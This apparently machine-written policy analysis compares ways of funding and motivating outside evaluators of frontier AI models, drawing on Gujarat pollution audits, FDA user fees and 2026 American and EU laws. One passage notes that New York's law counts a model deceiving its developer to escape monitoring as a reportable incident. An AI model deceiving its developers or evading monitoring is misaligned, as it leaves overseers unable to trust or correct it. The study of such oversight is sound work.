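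This is an all-pay auction, meaning the losers don't get back what they spent. The state receives none of this money and has to provide the rewards.

With only a minimum score, a developer spends just enough to reach it. With the reward, it does best to spend

p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where p is the cost of reaching the minimum, v is what the reward is worth to this developer, and F(v) is the share of participating developers that value the reward less. The result is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no developer can do better by changing its spending while the others keep to theirs.

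Suppose reaching the minimum costs 50, and developers value the reward at anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly. A developer that values it at 60 spends 68, or 18 above the minimum. Its 60% chance of winning is worth 36 on average, so it gains 18 from the contest after subtracting the extra 18 it spent. Spending only 8 above the minimum would lower its chance to 40% and its gain to 16. Spending 32 above the minimum would raise its chance to 80% but also lower its gain to 16.

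Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a minimum score alone. They calculated both figures from assumed distributions of how much developers value approval and the reward, not from real developers' behaviour. They also simulated 100,000 auctions between two developers and confirmed that a developer does worse if it departs from the formula.

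The 20% refers to spending, so the gain in safety depends on what the money buys. Part of the 15% increase in participation comes from the reward, because the rule used for comparison doesn't offer one. Higher participation doesn't necessarily improve safety either, because developers that don't take part can't release their models, so more participation means more models on the market.

The only experiment with trained models tested the assumption that better compliance costs more. Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify gender from photographs of faces, and varied how much of the training data came from a minority racial group. As that share rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Collecting more data costs money, so the result supports the assumption for fairness, but the assumption may not hold for dangerous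 capabilities.

### Dangers that the score doesn't measure

A compliance score can cover only what the regulator knows how to measure. That may be enough for a known problem, such as how often a model helps with dangerous requests about biology. An undiscovered danger doesn't lower the score, so a developer gains nothing in the auction by finding it.

The reward can even draw money away from the search for new dangers. Suppose the developer in the example has a fixed safety budget of 68 and moves 10 of it from raising its score to looking for dangers that the score doesn't cover. Its chance of winning falls from 60% to 40%, which costs it 12 on average. If it reports a new danger, the regulator may add it to the next test, which could lower the developer's future score.

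Bornstein and colleagues assume that developers and the regulator test models on the same kind of data. This makes the scores comparable, but it lets developers prepare for the test. They leave the design of a realistic scoring procedure to future work, and suggest that developers give the regulator access to the model, with audits and the threat of legal action to deter cheating. They also cite the Future of Life Institute's safety index, in which experts grade companies partly on how they identify risks and prepare for extreme ones. Such grades reward a developer for a good process, but they don't show whether that process has found the dangers in a particular model.

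A regulator could test the search more directly by hiding a known capability in a copy of the model and checking whether the developer's testers find it. The developer would then score better by looking harder. But testers who are good at finding planted capabilities might still miss a kind of danger that the regulator hadn't thought to plant.

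## Who pays the evaluator

An outside evaluator can replace a developer's empty test with a real one, but only if it can afford to report a danger. That depends largely on where its money comes from. The table compares five funding arrangements in their usual form, though a contract or law can change the details.

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the result first | What reporting a danger can cost the evaluator |
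|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | The next contract |
| A pooled fund | The fund | The fund, or the fund and the developer together | Little directly, though the fund may lose a contributor |
| A public agency, from a levy | The agency | The agency | Part of its budget, if the finding reduces the earnings that the levy taxes |
| A public agency, from general taxation | The agency | The agency | Political support, if ministers want the developer to succeed |
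| Charities | The evaluator itself, if the developer agrees | The evaluator | Access to the next model |

A developer that hires its own evaluator can hire a different one next time. If an evaluator makes a profit of $2 million on each test and expects to test five more models for the same developer, a report that ends the relationship costs it $10 million (these amounts are again invented). A pooled fund removes this threat because the evaluator's next job comes from the fund.

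An agency funded by a levy on developers' revenue loses money when its findings keep products off the market. With a levy of 0.1% and revenue of 50,000, the agency has 50 to spend on testing. If its findings block products that would have brought in 5,000 of that revenue, its budget falls to 45. General taxation breaks this link, but then the budget depends on politicians, who may want their country's developers to beat foreign competitors. Donors to a charity have no such interest, although donors who worry about AI may be more impressed by alarming findings than by reassuring ones.

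A developer that sees the result first can fix a fault before release, as OpenAI did with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio told it about one. The harm comes when the developer can also stop the evaluator from telling anyone else.

Some conflicts of interest remain no matter who pays the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that evaluators often recruit from AI companies, so their staff may still own shares in a company they test. They may also hope to work for one later.

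### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence on the effects of changing who pays the evaluator comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to send the state's pollution board a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to sample air and water.

The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and to renew a certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all considered the reports unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

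Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They chose about half at random, 233 factories, for a new system, and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees ($900), which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
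- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

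Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. At these factories, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors reported that 7% of factories were above the limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors reported 73% of their particle readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

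Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. They still misreported some results, putting 39% of particle readings just below the limit when the engineers found 14% there. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one, so an influx of more honest auditors can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted less than those in the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

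The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution. These factories had the most to lose from an honest report, because the board warned of closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

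### What the experiment can and cannot separate

The experiment shows that the four changes worked in combination, but not how much random assignment, central payment or repeated readings each contributed, because every factory in the new system got all three and the sample was too small to test them separately.

The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, reported pollution at factories in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those in the old system. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonus probably made auditors more accurate, but this assumes that nothing else changed for only one group at that moment. There is also tentative evidence that the repeated readings helped, because auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked reported more accurately at their old-system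 factories too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with checks. Random assignment also fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

A second experiment in Gujarat tested whether more frequent inspections would by themselves reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, gives preliminary results. Extra teams of retired board staff raised the average number of inspections from 1.39 to 3.14 a year. The board cited the inspected factories for more than twice as many violations, but it didn't impose significantly more costly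 penalties, and pollution didn't fall significantly. For AI, this suggests that paying for more evaluations may achieve little if nobody acts on the findings.

The experiment didn't test a levy, because the central pool held research money and the factories paid nothing into it. Duflo and colleagues recommend that the board fill the pool by charging the factories, and treat failure to pay as an offence. They put the extra cost at about $580 per factory a year ($400 for proper audits and $180 for repeated readings). They tentatively estimate the benefit from lower pollution at over $7,000 per factory, but they can't rule out that society gained nothing overall.

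The method would be harder to apply to AI. An engineer can show that a pollution auditor was wrong by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet. A second AI evaluator can also show that the first missed a danger by finding it, but if neither finds one, both may have elicited the model's capabilities poorly. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified evaluators, and an AI fund would have far fewer to choose from than the 42 audit firms Gujarat had in the first year of the experiment. Assignments might also need to last several years, since Duflo and colleagues note that yearly changes are wasteful where an auditor needs time to get to know a client.

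### User fees for medicines

Drug approval in the United States shows what can happen when an industry pays for its regulator over many years. In 1992, amid concern that approvals took too long, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and spend them on reviewers, and it set goals for how quickly the agency should finish a review. By the 2014 fiscal year, the fees provided $760 million, more than 60% of what the FDA's drug centre spent on reviewing medicines, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014).

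The fees did what Congress wanted. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the fees had paid for more reviewers and that approval times had shortened for both urgent and ordinary medicines. Becker's Hospital Review's *Quicker FDA drug approval leads to increased drug withdrawals* reports that the average approval time for medicines with new active ingredients fell by 52%, from 33.6 months in 1979–1986 to about 16 months after the act.

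Researchers disagree about how the act affected drug safety. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reported that 26.7% of medicines approved after the act later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. The study couldn't establish that faster approval caused the difference, according to FDAnews' *Speedy FDA Approvals Could Jeopardize Safety*.

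The record looks more reassuring when only withdrawals are counted. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development found that companies had withdrawn 7 of the 217 medicines approved in the 1980s (3.2%) and 11 of the 311 approved in the 1990s (3.5%), as Pharmaceutical Executive's *Study Shows Faster Approval Does Not Affect Safety* reports. But withdrawals are so rare that a moderate change in safety would be hard to see in these numbers. The 2014 study also counted warnings, which are more common.

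The most useful finding for AI, from a team led by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University, is that approvals bunched just before the deadlines the act set. Medicines approved in the last two months before a deadline later had significantly more safety problems than those approved at other times, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008). Reviewers may have rushed, but difficult cases may also be more likely to take until the deadline.

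If haste was the cause, the trouble came from a condition attached to the money. Developers that pay a levy for evaluation might likewise expect quick results. In the first example of the basic model, suppose a deadline cuts the evaluator's chance of finding a danger from 80% to 60%. If the danger would cause 5,000 of harm and a repair costs 100, the deadline makes society lose an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 4,900 = 98 per model. A faster decision would have to be worth at least that much to users and the developer to justify the deadline.

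### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund for AI called the AI Assessment Fund, inspired by the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up a joint association to inspect and insure boilers. Similar bodies now inspect cars and medical devices.

Under the proposal, each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie estimated in 2025 that each company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, and charities could add more.

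The rate is low enough to leave a developer's decision about testing almost unchanged. A developer that bought $20 million of computing equipment for tests would owe an extra $10,000. A levy that only has to pay for evaluators can therefore avoid most of the damage that a high levy without deductions would do. But because the levy is on capital spending, a company that builds data centres would pay on them, while a developer that rents computing power from it might pay very little unless the fund also counted rent.

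**Free riding.** Each company would benefit from the fund even if it paid nothing. Suppose five developers are each supposed to contribute 30, and every 1 in the fund saves them 3 in total, because a disaster at one would drive customers away from all of them. The savings are shared equally, so each developer gains 0.6. If all five pay, each receives 90 for its 30, a net gain of 60. A developer that drops out while the others pay gains 72. All five have the same reason to leave, so the fund ends up empty unless the levy is compulsory.

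The fund could instead refuse to test models from companies that don't contribute, to make customers suspicious of those models. But those may be the models the public most wants tested. Members can also free ride by cutting their own testing and leaving the work to the fund's evaluators, as in the earlier example of a compulsory outside test without a surcharge.

Antitrust law limits what rival companies may agree on. If developers jointly decided what to pay evaluators and which tests to accept, they could keep both fees and standards low. As the main buyer of evaluations, the fund could also push fees below the cost of good work, as happened with audits in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit organisation to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began this way, under the independent Meridian Institute.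 If a law set the contribution, developers wouldn't have to agree on it.

Even when the fund pays an evaluator, the developer still controls access to the model. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis, so that evaluators don't expose trade secrets or the model's weights. They also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund could do little more than expel a company that retaliates, which would also end that company's contributions.

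A fund can come to serve the companies that pay for it. Suppose two companies contribute 50 each and three contribute 10 each. If one of the large contributors leaves after a critical report, the fund loses 38% of its income. Its managers therefore have a reason to choose lenient evaluators, even though no developer pays an evaluator directly. Contributors would have less power if they had to commit to several years of payments in advance, or if payment were compulsory.

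Contributors could also influence the list of approved test methods, since industry would have a say in it. As a further safeguard, Koivula and Tlaie propose moving evaluators to a different company after a set period. Gujarat's old system already had such a limit, but it did little good because the factory also chose the next auditor. Rotation is more promising when the fund chooses the next evaluator.

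### Paying for vigilance or by bounty

A fund or agency also has to decide what to pay evaluators for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that paying them only when they catch something can result in no one looking for problems.

In the model of a regulatory market, the government licenses private regulators, and every AI company has to use one. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good methods for detecting unsafe development. Companies see this decision before they choose how to behave. They may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when their regulator has invested.

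The government can pay in two ways. A bounty rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A vigilance payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any regulator that missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. The table shows what a regulator earns when investing costs 1 and the payment is 1.2. In this example, a regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time if it invests and never if it doesn't.

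| How companies behave | Bounty, invests | Bounty, doesn't invest | Vigilance, invests | Vigilance, doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good regulator | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why the bounty fails. If the regulator invests, companies behave safely and there is nobody to catch, so the regulator has paid 1 for nothing. Under the vigilance payment, the same regulator keeps its 1.2, while one that didn't invest loses the money when the government discovers the unsafe companies. In general, if investing costs *k* and a regulator that doesn't invest still catches a company with probability *p*, the vigilance payment *g* is large enough when

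*g* > *k*/(1 − *p*²)

With *p* at zero, the payment only has to exceed the cost of investing.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copy whoever does best. With bounties, regulators stopped investing, and companies stayed unsafe even where society would have preferred safety. With vigilance payments, many regulators invested and deterred unsafe behaviour. Others did not, because once companies are safe out of habit, a regulator earns more by letting its methods decay (top row of the table). The payments also slowed some companies down when the risk was too low to justify it.

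The advantage of vigilance payments over bounties depends on companies responding to good regulators. If companies are unsafe regardless, investing is worthwhile only with a bounty above 1.67 or a vigilance payment above 2.78. The simulation also assigns regulators to companies, so it leaves out the problem that ruined the audits in Gujarat, where factories could choose a lenient auditor.

Dangerous capabilities differ from unsafe behaviour in that even a careful developer can train a dangerous model without knowing it. An evaluator paid by bounty would therefore still have dangers to find, but fewer as developers improved. In the first example of the basic model, a test costing 20 finds a danger 8% of the time, so the bounty has to be 250 to cover the cost. If the developer has already run an equally good, independent test and repaired what it found, 2% of models are still dangerous. An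 evaluator then finds a danger 1.6% of the time, so the bounty has to be 1,250.

Vigilance payments become expensive when dangers are rare. Suppose every missed danger eventually comes to light and the evaluator then forfeits its fee. If the developer has not run its own test first, an evaluator that runs a real test keeps the fee 98% of the time, and one that runs an empty test keeps it 90% of the time. A real test costs the evaluator 20, so the extra eight percentage points make it worth running only if the fee is above 250.

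A separate penalty would be cheaper. With a fee of 30 and a penalty of 300 for each missed danger, a real test earns the evaluator 4 on average and an empty test earns it nothing. But a small non-profit might not be able to pay 300, and a penalty imposed after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

The payer can plant dangers for the evaluator to find instead of waiting for real ones. Duflo and colleagues describe a contract proposed by the economist Rahman, in which an employer might secretly add $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. For AI, the fund could hide a known capability in the copy of the model that it gives the evaluator. If it did this in half of all tests, and the evaluator forfeited its fee whenever it missed the hidden capability, the evaluator would prefer to run a real test at any fee above 50. The developer would have to cooperate,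 and the evaluator would still need to look for dangers that nobody had planted.

### How METR is paid

The evaluator METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. As of November 2026, METR says on its website that it is funded by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Some of its money is public, since a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks, and it lists AISI among its supporters.

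Independence of this kind is expensive. Barnes, METR's founder, explains that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff who can judge the companies' increasingly complex safety arguments. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. At the rate Koivula and Tlaie propose, two of the largest contributors could provide more than that in a year. But METR would have to change its policy to accept money from AI companies, even through a fund.

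METR accepts a significant amount of free tokens from AI companies, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. This is a weaker tie than a fee, because METR can't pay salaries with tokens, but it isn't trivial. The median run in AISI's Zero Energy test cost $168, and at that price 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million. A company that disliked METR's findings could stop supplying the tokens. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

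Access is harder to replace than tokens. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an early statement in which METR said that it had run only informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and that evaluators needed formal arrangements with a commitment to give them access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since taken part in METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Donors can pay for another such study, but developers would still have to agree to take part.

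## Levies and fees in laws and bills

American laws and bills of 2026 charge developers for the regulator's administrative work. Where they also require an outside check, they generally leave each developer to hire the checker. The charges do not rise with the level of danger and are too small to change how much a developer tests.

### New York's charge for running an office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm DWT. The act's text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies its main duties to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue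 above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A developer covered by the act may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs of administering the act. The statement lists the developer's names, offices, main owners and contacts. None of this information depends on what a model can do, so a developer can't reduce its share of the costs by testing less.

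The money goes towards a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The act charges developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of the work, but doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November, says that payments will fall due but gives no formula either. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to set one.

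### Equal shares, revenue shares and hourly bills

Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five developers have a combined revenue of $50 billion. The largest earns $20 billion and the smallest $600 million. (These amounts are invented.)

With equal shares, each developer pays $2 million. This works like a fixed licence fee, so it has no effect on testing once a developer is in the market. The smallest developer pays 0.33% of its revenue, and the largest pays 0.01%.

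With revenue shares, the largest developer pays $4 million and the smallest $120,000. If *B* is the office's budget, *r* the developer's revenue and *R* the revenue of all developers together, a developer pays *Br*/*R*, and its marginal rate is

*B*(*R* − *r*)/*R*²

The largest developer's marginal rate is 0.012%, although it pays 0.02% of its revenue overall. The marginal rate is lower because the total bill is fixed, so when one developer's sales fall, the others make up most of the difference.

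In the first example of the basic model, an undetected danger costs the developer $600 million in sales. Losing those sales would lower the largest developer's share of the charge by about $73,000. The test has an 8% chance of preventing the loss, so the charge reduces the test's $20 million value by about $5,800.

DIGIT could also bill each developer for the hours it spends on that developer's reports. If examining a reported danger took $1 million of staff time, the test would be worth $80,000 less to the developer. That is still very little, but hourly billing would make developers pay more for finding and reporting a danger. Spreading the cost over all developers would avoid this.

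A pro rata charge lets DIGIT recover its full costs even if its findings reduce one developer's sales, as long as the remaining developers can pay. Under a levy at a fixed percentage of sales, the same findings could reduce the agency's budget.

### What New York's law requires of testing

The charge pays for administration, and the act doesn't require DIGIT to test models itself. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess dangerous capabilities and use outside evaluators. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The act sets no minimum standard for tests and doesn't require outside testing.

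Developers do have to follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier example, withholding the model was the only remedy and the test was worth −$4 million. A developer that had promised this test in its framework would pay at most $3 million for skipping it, so breaking the promise would still be cheaper. The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise little, since it applies to broken promises.

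PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that a proposed successor, RAISE Act 2.0, would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. Skipping the test would then cost more than running it if the violation lasted five days. The bill would also require annual outside safety audits and cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. Some of those developers might earn almost nothing, so they would contribute little if shares were based on revenue, even though DIGIT might spend as much time on them as on the largest company.

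Two definitions in the current act protect testing. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but exclude deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The act also doesn't count giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation as deploying it, so a developer can let outsiders test a model before publishing the report required for release.

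New York has found money for evaluation from sources other than levies. The governor has launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The project has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Spread evenly over five years, that would be $11 million a year. The RAISE Act doesn't oblige developers to give the centre access to their models, so, like METR, it may depend on their cooperation.

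### The FRONTIER Act and its private verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, would require outside checks. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. That earlier House discussion draft included a three-year freeze on state AI laws, which 203 state lawmakers opposed in a letter, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

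The bill uses the same threshold as New York, 10²⁶ calculations, and sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether the developer follows its own framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

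AI spending includes money spent on evaluation. A developer that meets the revenue requirement and has spent $9.99 billion could therefore become "very large" by buying a $20 million test. Few developers will be that close to the spending threshold, but excluding evaluation from the definition of AI spending would fix this.

A large developer chooses its own auditor and may pay it. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's results. Anthropic's draft bill, AEGIS, likewise lets developers pay their evaluators if payment doesn't depend on results.

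This rule prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still decline to rehire an auditor over an unfavorable one. The bill doesn't require auditors to be assigned at random or paid from a central pool, both of which were part of the reform in Gujarat.

The section on licensed verifiers requires very large developers to retain a verifier but doesn't ban paying verifiers by result. It leaves that issue to regulations on conflicts of interest, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to write within 180 days. Verifiers would have to report where their money comes from and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The regulations would need to explain how a verifier can meet that standard if all its customers are AI developers.

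### What a verifier could lose

The bill gives verifiers some reasons to be honest with the government. A verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce or validate the findings, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

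The licence therefore works like a vigilance payment, which an evaluator keeps unless it misses something it should have caught. How well this works depends on how many clients the verifier has. Suppose each client is worth $10 million in future profit, and an honest but critical report loses the verifier one client. A lenient report keeps them all, unless the Under Secretary discovers the leniency and revokes the licence. With *n* clients, honesty leaves the verifier with 10(*n* − 1) in millions of dollars. If the chance of discovery is *d*, leniency leaves it with 10*n*(1 − *d*) on average. Honesty pays better when

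*d* > 1/*n*

A verifier with five clients has a financial reason to be honest if the chance of discovery is above 20%. With two clients, the chance must be above 50%, and a verifier with only one client gains nothing financially from honesty even if discovery is certain. Since very few companies would count as very large developers, many verifiers might have only one or two such clients. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on the number of verifiers and on anything that threatens their independence.

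Victims of a catastrophe couldn't sue a licensed verifier unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This protection might attract more evaluators to the market, but it would also remove the threat of damages for careless work.

Verifiers would assess a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and "mitigation of detected risks". A verifier could criticise weak elicitation as poor monitoring, but the bill doesn't expressly require verifiers to run their own tests for dangerous capabilities. The Under Secretary would set the minimum requirements for an assessment, and whether those include testing could matter more than who pays for the assessment.

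### Emergency orders and the cost of finding a danger

A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model under a provisional order for up to 45 days, and after that under a renewable final order for 90 days.

A developer might fear that its own test would lead to such an order. In the first example, suppose the model earns its $1,000 million in revenue over one year and each danger the developer finds leads to a 45-day suspension. The suspension costs $123 million in sales, so the value of the test falls from $20 million to about $10 million. If a final order then follows and lasts the full 90 days, the total loss is $370 million and the test is worth about −$10 million.

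Most findings wouldn't meet the standard of an imminent catastrophe. The Secretary would also have to lift the order once the danger was no longer imminent, so a developer that could fix its model quickly would lose much less. The possibility of an order could still discourage testing for dangers that the developer couldn't fix, unless an outside evaluator was likely to find them anyway.

The bill's fee would be too small to affect any of this. Large developers would pay only enough to cover the cost of registration. The bill provides no money for licensing verifiers, reading their reports or preparing emergency orders.

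### Overlapping state and federal charges

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and it is not law. The original text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas including transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of these areas covers any requirement to register as a condition of developing a model, so the bill could have put New York's registration requirement and charge in doubt.

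On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised text wasn't public at the end of November. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican holds the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

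Illinois will also have audits before any federal rule. The Paypers reports that the state's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent safety compliance audits to requirements similar to California's. A compliance audit can show that a developer followed its plan, but a developer that follows a weak plan can still miss a danger.

A developer that sells throughout the United States may soon face audits required by several governments. If three governments each required a separate $5 million audit, the developer would pay $15 million, mostly to establish the same facts three times. A state could instead accept another state's audit and spend its own money on tests for dangerous capabilities.

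### The European Union's supervisory fee

The European Union already charges large technology companies for their supervision. Under Article 43 of its Digital Services Act, the European Commission recovers its supervision costs from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It divides these costs mainly by number of users, and no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. The fees came to about €45 million in the first year.

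Under the cap, companies without profits pay nothing, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, complained that others had to make up the difference. The same cap would suit AI badly, since a developer can spend billions on a dangerous model before making a profit. Raising €45 million under the cap requires companies with a combined net income of at least €90 billion.

The fee has little effect on what platforms look for. A platform at the cap pays 0.05% of its profit, and a platform below the cap pays according to its number of users. A platform could lower its fee by reporting fewer users, so the user count matters more to it than anything it might discover about risks.

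Meta and TikTok sued the Commission over the fee. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting their fees for 2023, because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in those decisions instead of in a general regulation. The court didn't reject the idea of a fee, and it left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the procedure. New York's courts apply different law, but the case suggests that DIGIT should publish its formula as a rule before it charges developers.

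The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no comparable annual fee for developers of general-purpose models. The European AI Office, which is part of the Commission and draws on public money, supervises them.

### The rate that would pay for evaluators

Government testing institutes have small budgets compared with the companies they test. AISI's budget in 2025 was about £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Together, these come to about $100 million a year.

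If developers' combined revenue is $50 billion, as in the New York example, a levy of 0.2% would pay for both institutes. The rate would have to be 1% if revenue were $10 billion and 0.1% if it were $100 billion. The table is based on revenue of $50 billion, the first example of the basic model, and a levy on revenue without deductions, which is the kind that discourages testing most in that example.

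| Levy on revenue | Money raised per year | Value of the $20 million test | Dangers found if the developer chooses its own spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20.0 million | 68.4% |
| 0.02%, enough for a $10 million office | $10 million | $20.0 million | 68.4% |
| 0.2%, enough for both institutes | $100 million | $19.9 million | 68.3% |
| 2%, enough for ten times their budgets | $1 billion | $19.0 million | 68.0% |
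| 20%, to share the gains of AI | $10 billion | $10.4 million | 63.7% |

With a 0.2% levy, the developer spends about $19,000 less on its own tests, out of $10.8 million. Lawmakers who want to pay for evaluators therefore need not worry much about which costs developers can deduct. Deductions become important for a levy meant to share the gains of AI, because its rate may have to be a hundred times higher.

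How the levy's revenue is spent matters far more than the testing that the levy discourages. A levy of 0.2% would reduce testing enough to raise the expected harm from each model by about $190,000, if an undetected danger does $5 billion of harm. Suppose the levy also pays for a $20 million outside test of each model after the developer has tested and repaired it. If the outside test finds 80% of the remaining dangers and the developer repairs them, the test is worth about $104 million to society. This estimate assumes that the outside testers don't miss the same dangers as the developer. The benefit would be smaller if the developer did less testing because it expected the outsiders to do the work.

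With the contributions that Koivula and Tlaie propose for their pooled fund, between two and ten companies could cover the two institutes' combined budgets.

Thorough evaluation may cost more than current budgets provide. If every frontier developer released several models a year, and each needed months of specialists' time, $100 million would cover only a small part of the work. But the table shows that even at ten times current budgets, the share of dangers that developers find themselves falls by less than half a percentage point.

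### Whether to earmark the money

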